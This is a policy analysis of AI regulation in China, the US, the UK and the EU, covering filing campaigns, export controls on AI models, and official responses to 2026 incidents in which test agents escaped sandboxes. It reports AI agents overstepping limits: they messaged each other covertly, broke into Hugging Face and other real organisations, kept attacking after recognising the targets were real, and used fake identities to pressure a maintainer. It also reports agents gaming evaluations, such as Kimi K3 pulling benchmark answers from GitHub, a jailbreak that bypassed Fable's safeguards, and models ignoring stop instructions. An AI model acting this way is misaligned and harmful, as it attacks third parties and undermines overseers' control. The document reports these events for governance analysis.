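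The first national campaign followed in 2025. It dealt first with unfiled models, training data and content labels, then with people who misused AI to spread rumours, pornography or impersonations. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) gives figures for the opening phase, and TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) gives figures for Shanghai, which are probably included in the national total. In February 2026 the CAC acted against accounts that had posted AI-generated material without the label required since September 2025 (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content*, 2026).

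The 2026 campaign was much larger. It was planned to last four months and would also check whether models had completed their registration and safety reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* reported the results of the first phase, and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported those of the second.

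| Action | AI products or sites | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, from late April 2025 | About 2,700 agents | Over 820,000 | Over 1,400 |
| National campaign, April to June 2025 | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 |
| Unlabelled content, February 2026 | No figure | Over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| National campaign 2026, first phase | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
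| National campaign 2026, second phase, to 2 September | Over 2,400 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 |

Few of these cases involved frontier developers. The examples in the CAC's notice, Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), include accounts that used AI to rewrite classic novels for clicks, faked disaster footage and put celebrities' faces on dancers. The "agents" it mentions had cover pictures and personal profiles, some of them pornographic, so they were closer to chatbot characters than to systems that carry out long tasks alone. Services that refused to make corrections faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. The notice does not give the number that received each penalty.

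Official action against well-known AI companies has usually concerned personal data or content. In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre named 35 apps that had collected users' data illegally, including Zhipu's and Moonshot's chatbots (OECD, *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi*, 2025). The next month Shanghai officials summoned the operators of Zhumengdao, a companion app, because its characters had produced vulgar conversations, and ordered them to fix the app's content review and protect minors.

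According to etnet's *內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*, the CAC cited MiniMax, a leading developer, as an example of good practice for blocking people who tried to use its models to write viruses and phishing software. This was the closest the 2026 campaign came to addressing a severe risk. Public accounts up to early December 2026 include no penalties over help with weapons, dangerous cyber capabilities or loss of control, although a senior CAC official warned in September about frontier models that break out of test environments.

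On 6 December the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau reported on this year's inspections of models and services that had already completed filing or registration. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the source, labelling or use of their training data, and over 200 services lacked the required security grading, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. Some leading developers had left the vetting and training of data labellers entirely to contractors. Inspectors also found models whose safeguards attackers could bypass to extract personal data or internal passwords.

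The bureau wrote that filing is a condition of entry and does not prove that a service is safe. It criticised most operators for focusing on making their models "say fewer wrong things" while neglecting control over what happens to outputs and data. The filing tests reward that emphasis. The bureau did not publish how many companies it inspected, so the 60% could be a few dozen companies or several hundred.

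### Who evaluates the models

The developer is the main tester. It writes the question banks and grades the answers, or hires a third party to do so. Officials then review the file and can carry out inspections. Neither the measures nor the standard requires an assessor independent of the company.

Developers also helped to write the test. The standard's drafters include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, along with universities, the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the police ministry. Industry helps to draft technical standards in most countries, and companies know best what they can measure, but this means that several of the companies that have to reach the 90% pass rate also helped to set it.

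Tests for severe risks exist in China, but outside the filing system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, cites several. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) runs a benchmark in which some models, working in simulated computer systems, exceeded their permissions or ignored instructions to stop. In July 2026, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published the second version of a framework for managing frontier risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, publishes studies of AI safety governance, and an industry alliance has organised a voluntary safety commitment signed by Chinese companies.

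Most of these bodies depend on the state for money or status, so they are more independent of the developers than of the government. That matters more when they judge whether officials enforced the rules than when they test a model's hacking ability. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report has similar ties, since Zeng works at Beijing-AISI and the contributors include staff of Alibaba, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. But Ó hÉigeartaigh is at Cambridge and chairs the EU's Scientific Panel. Unlike the filing system, the report also calls for developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and to set the thresholds in advance, where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

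No Chinese authority has proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, the way METR now works inside Anthropic. Chinese standards do envisage outsiders testing and auditing open models.

### Internal models and open weights

A Chinese developer does not have to file a model that it uses only internally, even to write code and run its own research, because the filing requirement covers only services offered to the public. EU and California rules, by contrast, cover some risks from unreleased models. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a draft on AI ethics that the industry ministry and other departments published for comment in August 2025. It would require an expert review for research on certain systems, including highly autonomous decision-making systems, before anyone sells them.

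The measures do not clearly cover a company that only posts open model weights for download, because they apply to those who provide a service, including through an API. Whoever runs the model for the public in China must file. Big developers usually run their own apps there, so they have to file anyway. But filing covers the service as a whole, and the keyword filters and human monitors that the standard requires do not come with the weights. Someone in another country who downloads the model gets only the safeguards that were trained into it, which further training can remove.

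The 2026 campaign removed nine open-source datasets, so officials do care about open releases. Chinese companies still promote open-weight models, partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence.

### How binding is the regime?

China arguably binds developers more tightly than the other three jurisdictions do. A company needs official clearance before the public can use its model, which neither the EU nor any American state requires. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months until the CAC had finished its rules, then released several soon after the rules took effect. Chinese officials have removed thousands of products, while the EU's AI Office has yet to announce a fine against a model provider.

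One objection to the filing system is that it mostly polices content. ABC Color's report places the filing rules within Beijing's wider system of control over online information, and the minimum question counts support that reading. The published tests would not stop the release of a Chinese model that could write working exploits, as long as it refused questions on forbidden subjects. Unlike California's law, no Chinese rule requires developers to publish a safety framework, though they may do so voluntarily.

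Both descriptions are accurate, because one is about how much power officials have and the other about how they use it. China's binding rules on severe risks are probably weaker than the EU's, and weaker on paper than California's. Tse thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised". Government priorities are consistent with this view. Since early 2026 Beijing has pushed for AI in every industry, and it has not joined calls to slow the most capable models.

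The mandatory agent standard could change this faster than a new statute, because provincial offices already receive applications, companies run test banks, and officials can keep a service off the market. Its effect will depend largely on whether the drafters include tests of agents' capabilities or only add to the lists of prohibited content. Even a demanding standard would miss models that companies never release, unless it covered more than the public services to which the 2023 measures apply.

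## Export controls applied to AI models by the United States and China

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed applying export controls to the release of powerful open-weight models, which its filing rules barely cover. Export control laws require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. The US government had used the same kind of law against Anthropic four months earlier. It had no AI statute that could stop a release, and trade law was already available.

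### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable that got past its safeguards, and it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about this. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

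On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that Anthropic would have had to apply for each licence individually and that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff, because US law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

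The order restricted only foreign nationals, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes clear, although some accounts describe it as an order to withdraw the models. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone. American customers lost access because of how Anthropic complied, though with 90 minutes' notice it is hard to see what else the company could have done. Its older models stayed available.

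### A new use of an old power

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company that a particular export needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item.

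Both grounds are an awkward fit. The department had previously tried to control model weights, but never a model itself. Customers of Fable and Mythos never received the weights. They sent requests to Anthropic's servers, which returned answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power now. The military-intelligence rule covers particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including Canadians.

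The letter gave little explanation. A Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, quotes its warning about military intelligence users, while Bloomberg found no basis in it for why the restrictions were necessary. The two reports are compatible if Lutnick cited the legal test but gave no facts to show that Anthropic's models met it. The government did not publish the letter. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it.

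### How the controls ended

On 26 June a second letter exempted Mythos 5 from the controls for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that the company's engagement had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, but at first restored Mythos only to a set of US organisations.

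In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says that in more than 99% of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. The company also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for official testing.

Anthropic disputes that there was much to fix. It says every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an interest in this result, though anyone with Amazon's prompts could check it. If it is right, the controls denied foreigners an ability they could get elsewhere. An official had given Axios a different reason for the lockdown, to allow time to harden the government's own systems. A better classifier would not have addressed that concern, so the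 quick end to the lockdown suggests that officials' worries had shifted, or that Anthropic's promises mattered more to them than the technical fix.

### Is it licensing in practice?

The June executive order on voluntary testing disclaims any licensing requirement for frontier models, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner says the unpublished framework leaves questions open, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

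Conner made the argument at greater length for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats where Conner works. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early and determines when the public may have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. No single step amounts to licensing. But two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. On this view, once a company has suffered for refusing a request, the programme is voluntary in name only.

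The charge has also come from the right. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, a commentator who had predicted in early June that the order would lead to involuntary pre-approval thought the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases had proved the prediction correct. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) took the GPT-5.6 case to show that Anthropic had not been singled out.

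The US restrictions do not work like a licensing law, under which a company applies for approval, officials judge the application against a standard, and selling without approval is an offence. Anthropic put Fable on sale on 9 June without needing anyone's permission. Only one company has received a binding order, and officials withdrew it. The restriction on GPT-5.6 was a request, and there is no public sign of similar demands on Meta or xAI.

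The evidence since June favours Conner, however. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review, and the White House wants to review every new frontier model before allies get it, according to a senior official. No leading American developer is known to have released a model over the government's objection since Fable. Licensing is therefore a fair description of how OpenAI and Anthropic now release models, but only a plausible guess about the rest of the industry, because the framework and most of the reviews are secret.

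The label "licensing" can also mislead, since a proper licensing system would give companies more protection than they have. Conner's objection is that nobody can check how officials use the power, not that they have it, and Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Officials could give one political party early access before an election and refuse it to the other, or hold up a company while letting a rival in which the president's family had invested go ahead. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

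### China's Announcement 48

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In recent years Beijing has used it mostly for industries that China dominates, such as rare earths and battery materials, according to ChinaTalk (2026). On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions in Announcement 48. Of these, 23 concern AI, five biomedicine and 12 solar power. The ministries want to prohibit the export of 14 and require licences for 26.

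Six of the AI entries are prohibitions. They cover tools that generate malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, powerful agents for use in defence or core government systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also describes the 17 restricted AI entries, which range from chip design to software for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

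For frontier developers the entry that matters most covers the core technology of large models, meaning their weights, source code, architecture and methods of training and running them. A model falls under it if it meets any one of three criteria:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

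The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives the impression that a model must also have been trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data. The law firms and ChinaTalk treat such training as a separate entry.

The compute criterion is the same as California's, and no Chinese model meets it. The largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to Epoch AI figures that ChinaTalk cites. The parameter criterion fits Chinese models better. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they often build very large models that activate only a small part of the network for each task, which keeps training compute low. Four Chinese models already exceed two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. But a company could stay below the threshold by designing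 a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

The top-ten criterion is the vaguest. It can refer to overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not name a ranking body. Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, gives the example of DeepInfer, software for running models more efficiently that DeepSeek released four days after the announcement. DeepInfer could count as the core technology of a top-ten model because it supports a DeepSeek model that was then the most used on one popular platform.

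The draft is not final. Comments closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal. But one part took effect on 16 October, requiring companies to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any technology on the list, even if the export had already begun. ChinaTalk found no such requirement with earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks Beijing wants the data before it decides what to license.

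### One open-weight model, step by step

Suppose a Chinese company plans to post the weights of a new model online in December 2026. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and took 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

The model is on the list because it exceeds the parameter threshold, and meeting one criterion is enough. The company must then check its training data. If it used core data, the draft would prohibit the export. If it used important data, the model would also fall under the separate licensing entry, unless those data were lawfully public, or made up at most 0.1% of the training set (40 billion words out of 40 trillion) and the company met other conditions. This example assumes that the company used neither class of data and that its model does not specialize in malicious code.

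Under China's draft rules, a developer that openly releases a model's weights has to register but does not need a licence for now. Posting weights for anyone to use most naturally counts as authorising the use of Chinese technology abroad, which is one of the listed triggers for registration. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) supports this reading, reporting that an account affiliated with state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

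If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, the company will need a licence but should qualify for an automatic one. The ministry has implied that a company could export as soon as it had reported. No procedure exists yet, and Colville points out that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. Once published, the weights would be in the public domain and outside the controls, but the unpublished training code would remain controlled.

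The answer differs for other ways of taking the same model abroad, and the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) examines several of them in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*.

| Route abroad | Early December 2026 | If the draft is adopted unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers use it online, on servers in China | Neither, on the ministry's explanation | Neither |
| The company posts the weights for anyone | Registration | Automatic licence |
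| The company licenses the weights to one foreign customer | Registration | Ordinary licence |
| The company runs it on its own servers abroad | Unclear; registration if a foreign subsidiary receives the right to use it | Licence, possibly automatic |
| The weights were already public | Neither | Neither |

Lutnick treated foreigners' use of a model on American servers as an export. China's ministry exempts such online access but controls the transfer of the technology itself.

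Chinese companies may already be adjusting to the proposed export ban. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models, and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights. The proposed ban is unlikely to be the only reason. CrowdStrike, a security company, had reported hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and keeping weights private also protects revenue.

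### How the two governments used the power

| | US directive | China's Announcement 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Two models from one company | Every exporter of a listed technology |
| Speed | 90 minutes to comply | Registration at once; licences once the catalogue is final |
| Notice | A private request to pause | A month for comments on the draft, none on registration |
| Reasons given | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Risk of attacks on critical systems; keeping AI under human control |
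| Published criteria | None | Thresholds, some of them vague |

On paper, China's process was more orderly than the US one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the June directive and that none had needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Hoefer worries that such decisions accumulate into something like a rule before anyone has written one. Anthropic could not have known in advance what would trigger an order or what would end it.

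China's published criteria also give officials wide discretion. The ministry can add new triggers for registration by notice, and the top-ten test could cover almost any leading model. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, calls the revision routine and describes the licences for open-source releases as a form of "immediate approval upon filing". Colville expects Beijing to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, but notes that it would gain the power to delay or block one.

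Legal challenges are difficult in the United States because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued anyway, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's statutory authority. The end of the controls probably left the court little to decide, so the government's theory that access is an export remains untested. China's regulations on technology trade allow exporters to challenge a licensing decision, but a company that depends on the same ministry for its next licence may be reluctant to do so.

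### Choosing recipients and testing models

Export controls appeal to a government without a frontier AI law because they are binding and quick, and need no new vote. But they govern who receives a model, whereas a safety test examines what the model does, whoever is using it. Under Lutnick's letter, an American criminal could legally have used Fable if Anthropic had been able to keep it running for Americans, but a British hospital could not. The directive led to better safeguards and further tests by CAISI, but it required neither. Both came out of negotiations over lifting the directive, and once it was lifted, Anthropic's remaining commitments were voluntary.

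The Chinese draft comes closer to a safety rule in its ban on exporting tools for generating malicious code, because that entry depends on what the technology can do. But it would not stop a company from using such tools inside China. The two-trillion threshold is based on size, so it protects valuable technology as much as it limits danger. ChinaTalk interprets several of the AI entries as mainly about intellectual property.

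Controls on recipients can also hinder testing. AISI's British staff are foreign nationals, so under the June letter Anthropic would have needed a licence to let them examine either model, unless officials exempted them. With open weights, a government can intervene only before publication. Export licensing also doesn't cover harm that a model does before its developer has released it to anyone, as in the Hugging Face break-in, because nothing has been exported.

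## The 2026 test escapes and how four governments responded

Several alarming AI incidents in 2026 happened while developers were still testing their models. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. The EU, the United States, the UK and China all had to respond within a few months.

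### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. It had weakened the models' safeguards for the test and tried to cut the test off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its account of 26 August, a research model that it never planned to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing in June, played a smaller part.

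The agents were copies of these models working on separate tasks, and OpenAI meant them to have no contact with one another. They found ways to leave messages on an internal service and to reach the internet, then looked for the answers online. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and took full control of one. They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI's own customers' data was unaffected.

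The test's design contributed to the break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answer they needed, apparently because they expected the grading software to check how they had found it, although it did not.

OpenAI also missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July the company opened a security incident, fixed some flaws and resumed testing. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in. OpenAI traced the attack to its own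 models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began on 23 July. The company stopped all its cyber tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

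In each case a contractor called Irregular ran the test environment. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It kept going after recognising that the company was real.
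- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had found a fourth incident, from January, and judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Officials who relied only on the July account would have undercounted the incidents and had a milder explanation of them.

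### A British test and a Chinese model

The UK government's own testing also led to an incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

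In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

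Reports in August linked AISI to another case, involving Moonshot's Kimi K3. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, explains that the American start-up Frontier Security ran the test with Inspect, AISI's free testing software. The network settings allowed connections to GitHub, a site for sharing code, where K3 downloaded the benchmark's files and searched them for answers. *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, a Reuters report published by Asharq Al-Awsat, described K3 as escaping a test environment that AISI had developed. AISI called Frontier's account "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users were responsible for configuring the software. K3 cheated in a poorly isolated test but did not break into anyone's systems, so this case is much less serious than the American ones.

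### What Brussels knew before publication

The duty to report serious incidents already applied in July 2026, though the Commission could not yet punish companies for failing to report. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in from a company blog post. But a Commission official said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed it before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters, 31 July).

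The official is probably right, because the Commission knows what providers have told it and a member of parliament normally does not. But the Commission cannot have had much notice. OpenAI identified its models as responsible on 20 July and published on 21 July, which allowed a day's notice at most. Anthropic knew of its three incidents by 24 July, six days before it published.

Benifei's complaint still has some merit. In November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that companies did report incidents to the AI Office, but that the office had learned of some cases from the press. She did not say which ones. She added that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The AI Office most likely had brief notice of the two best-known disclosures and incomplete information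 about the rest.

### The EU's questions and the research exemption

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August, and they were general. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then described requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as an investigation of the hacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising that report, adds that the Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

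Virkkunen said the AI Office sent its questions about the incidents only on Friday, 6 November. If so, the Commission had its powers for 14 weeks before it formally asked about the events that had made them urgent. She also said the Act requires providers of very capable models to use external experts for testing, so the AI Office may be reading Article 55 more broadly than it is worded.

The November questions covered how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and where the EU was affected. According to Uuk, they also covered how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices, and reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that the Commission received the replies on 24 November.

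On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

A formal case would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research and development carried out before a model goes on the market. Several lawyers doubt that the Act covers accidents in internal tests. But the risk assessment that Article 55 requires also covers development, and the people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of that assessment during internal research.

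The exemption is hardest to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already headed for public release when its agents copied private test data from Hugging Face. It protects OpenAI best for the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never put that model on the market. The Commission may therefore have a stronger case if it argues that OpenAI's assessment of its released models should have covered how the company tested them, rather than treating the break-in itself as the breach.

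### The United States

No federal law required OpenAI or Anthropic to report the incidents, and neither of OpenAI's two public accounts mentions telling a federal agency. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill, which has not become law, would require large developers to be able to throttle their models.

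The administration's main public response was the September accord, in which the companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack other systems. The administration is not known to have issued any order like the one it used against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in June.

California's frontier AI law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, so Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on general state law. He issued a subpoena in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. As far as is publicly known, no other government had taken a developer to court over the incidents by early December. The subpoena also allowed California to demand internal documents from an unwilling company, a legal power that CAISI lacks.

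### The United Kingdom

The British government learned of its own incident from AISI's security team, which noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. It also warned GitHub, helped remove what the agents had left there, and planned an outside review by METR. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access in its tests and is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run.

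No British law required developers to report an escape, and AISI could not demand an explanation from OpenAI or Anthropic, though each company was working with AISI on its own incident. On 12 October Narayan announced the government's wider response. The most concrete part extended two pilots that had already helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems (WAM, 2026). Fixing these makes public services harder for both people and AI systems to break into.

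The idea of reporting serious AI incidents and near misses was still under study in early December. Narayan told developers to investigate unexpected behaviour and not to release systems they could not control, according to ITPro, but gave officials no new power to check whether they complied.

### China

Chinese officials had no special access to the American companies and presumably learned of the incidents from the news. Publicly, they mainly warned about foreign models. In mid-September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security, according to Prothom Alo. The same month a senior CAC official warned about frontier models that escape test environments.

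China issued its policy on AI agents in May, before the incidents. The policy advises detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, which is roughly what OpenAI failed to do in June, but the Reuters account in Prothom Alo mentions no duty to report such behaviour. President Xi Jinping's statement that AI should "always remain under human control" also came before OpenAI's disclosure.

China's four-hour deadline for reporting cybersecurity incidents most naturally applies to the organisation whose network has been attacked, so the developer of the attacking agent might not have to report anything. British critics expect the same gap in the UK.

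Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the July attack because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. The Chinese government can cite this in favour of open releases.

### The four responses compared

| | EU | United States | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How officials learned | The Commission says both companies told it before publication | No early notice on public record | AISI detected its own incident; no early notice of the others on record | Presumably from news reports |
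| Legal duty on developers to report | Yes, though lawyers dispute whether it covers internal tests | No federal duty; California's did not apply | None | None known for escapes during tests |
| Power to demand answers | Since 2 August | California's subpoena | None over developers | Over services offered in China |
| Main action | Questions on 6 November; formal proceedings reportedly planned | Accord on 29 September; California's lawsuit on 16 November | Changes to AISI's tests; October package | Public warnings; agent standard in preparation |
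| New duty to report test escapes by early December | None | None | None, but under study | None |

The EU had the most suitable law, but California was the first to take a developer to court, using a law that has nothing to do with AI. This was partly because the AI Office gained its powers only after the first disclosures. Bonta also did not have to show that a statute on AI models covers internal tests.

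This comparison favors governments that act in public. Much of what the AI Office, California and the White House do with developers is confidential, and Chinese officials could have questioned Moonshot or others without announcing it. The incidents also tested China's system much less than the American one, because none of the known break-ins involved a Chinese model. This may mean that Chinese developers had fewer such accidents, or only that they had less reason to search for them and publish the results.

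### When a reporting deadline starts

The incidents also show that a reporting deadline achieves little if it starts only when a company understands what has happened. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July. If the American state laws had all been in force and had covered the case, a 72-hour deadline like New York's, counting from then, would have expired on 23 July and California's on 4 August. OpenAI published on 21 July and would have met both deadlines by telling officials that day, but the agents had already accessed Hugging Face's servers by then.

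Counted from the alert of 27 June instead, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, ten days before the agents began using Hugging Face credentials, and California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. This is the case for reporting near misses, which the UK is studying. But OpenAI's staff had looked at the alert and decided that the test could continue. Officials receiving a report would have needed enough expertise to disagree, and a way to have the test stopped. Of the public bodies involved, AISI probably has the expertise but has no power to stop a developer's test.

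A company can also avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August. A duty to monitor tests while they run would address this more directly than a shorter deadline. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

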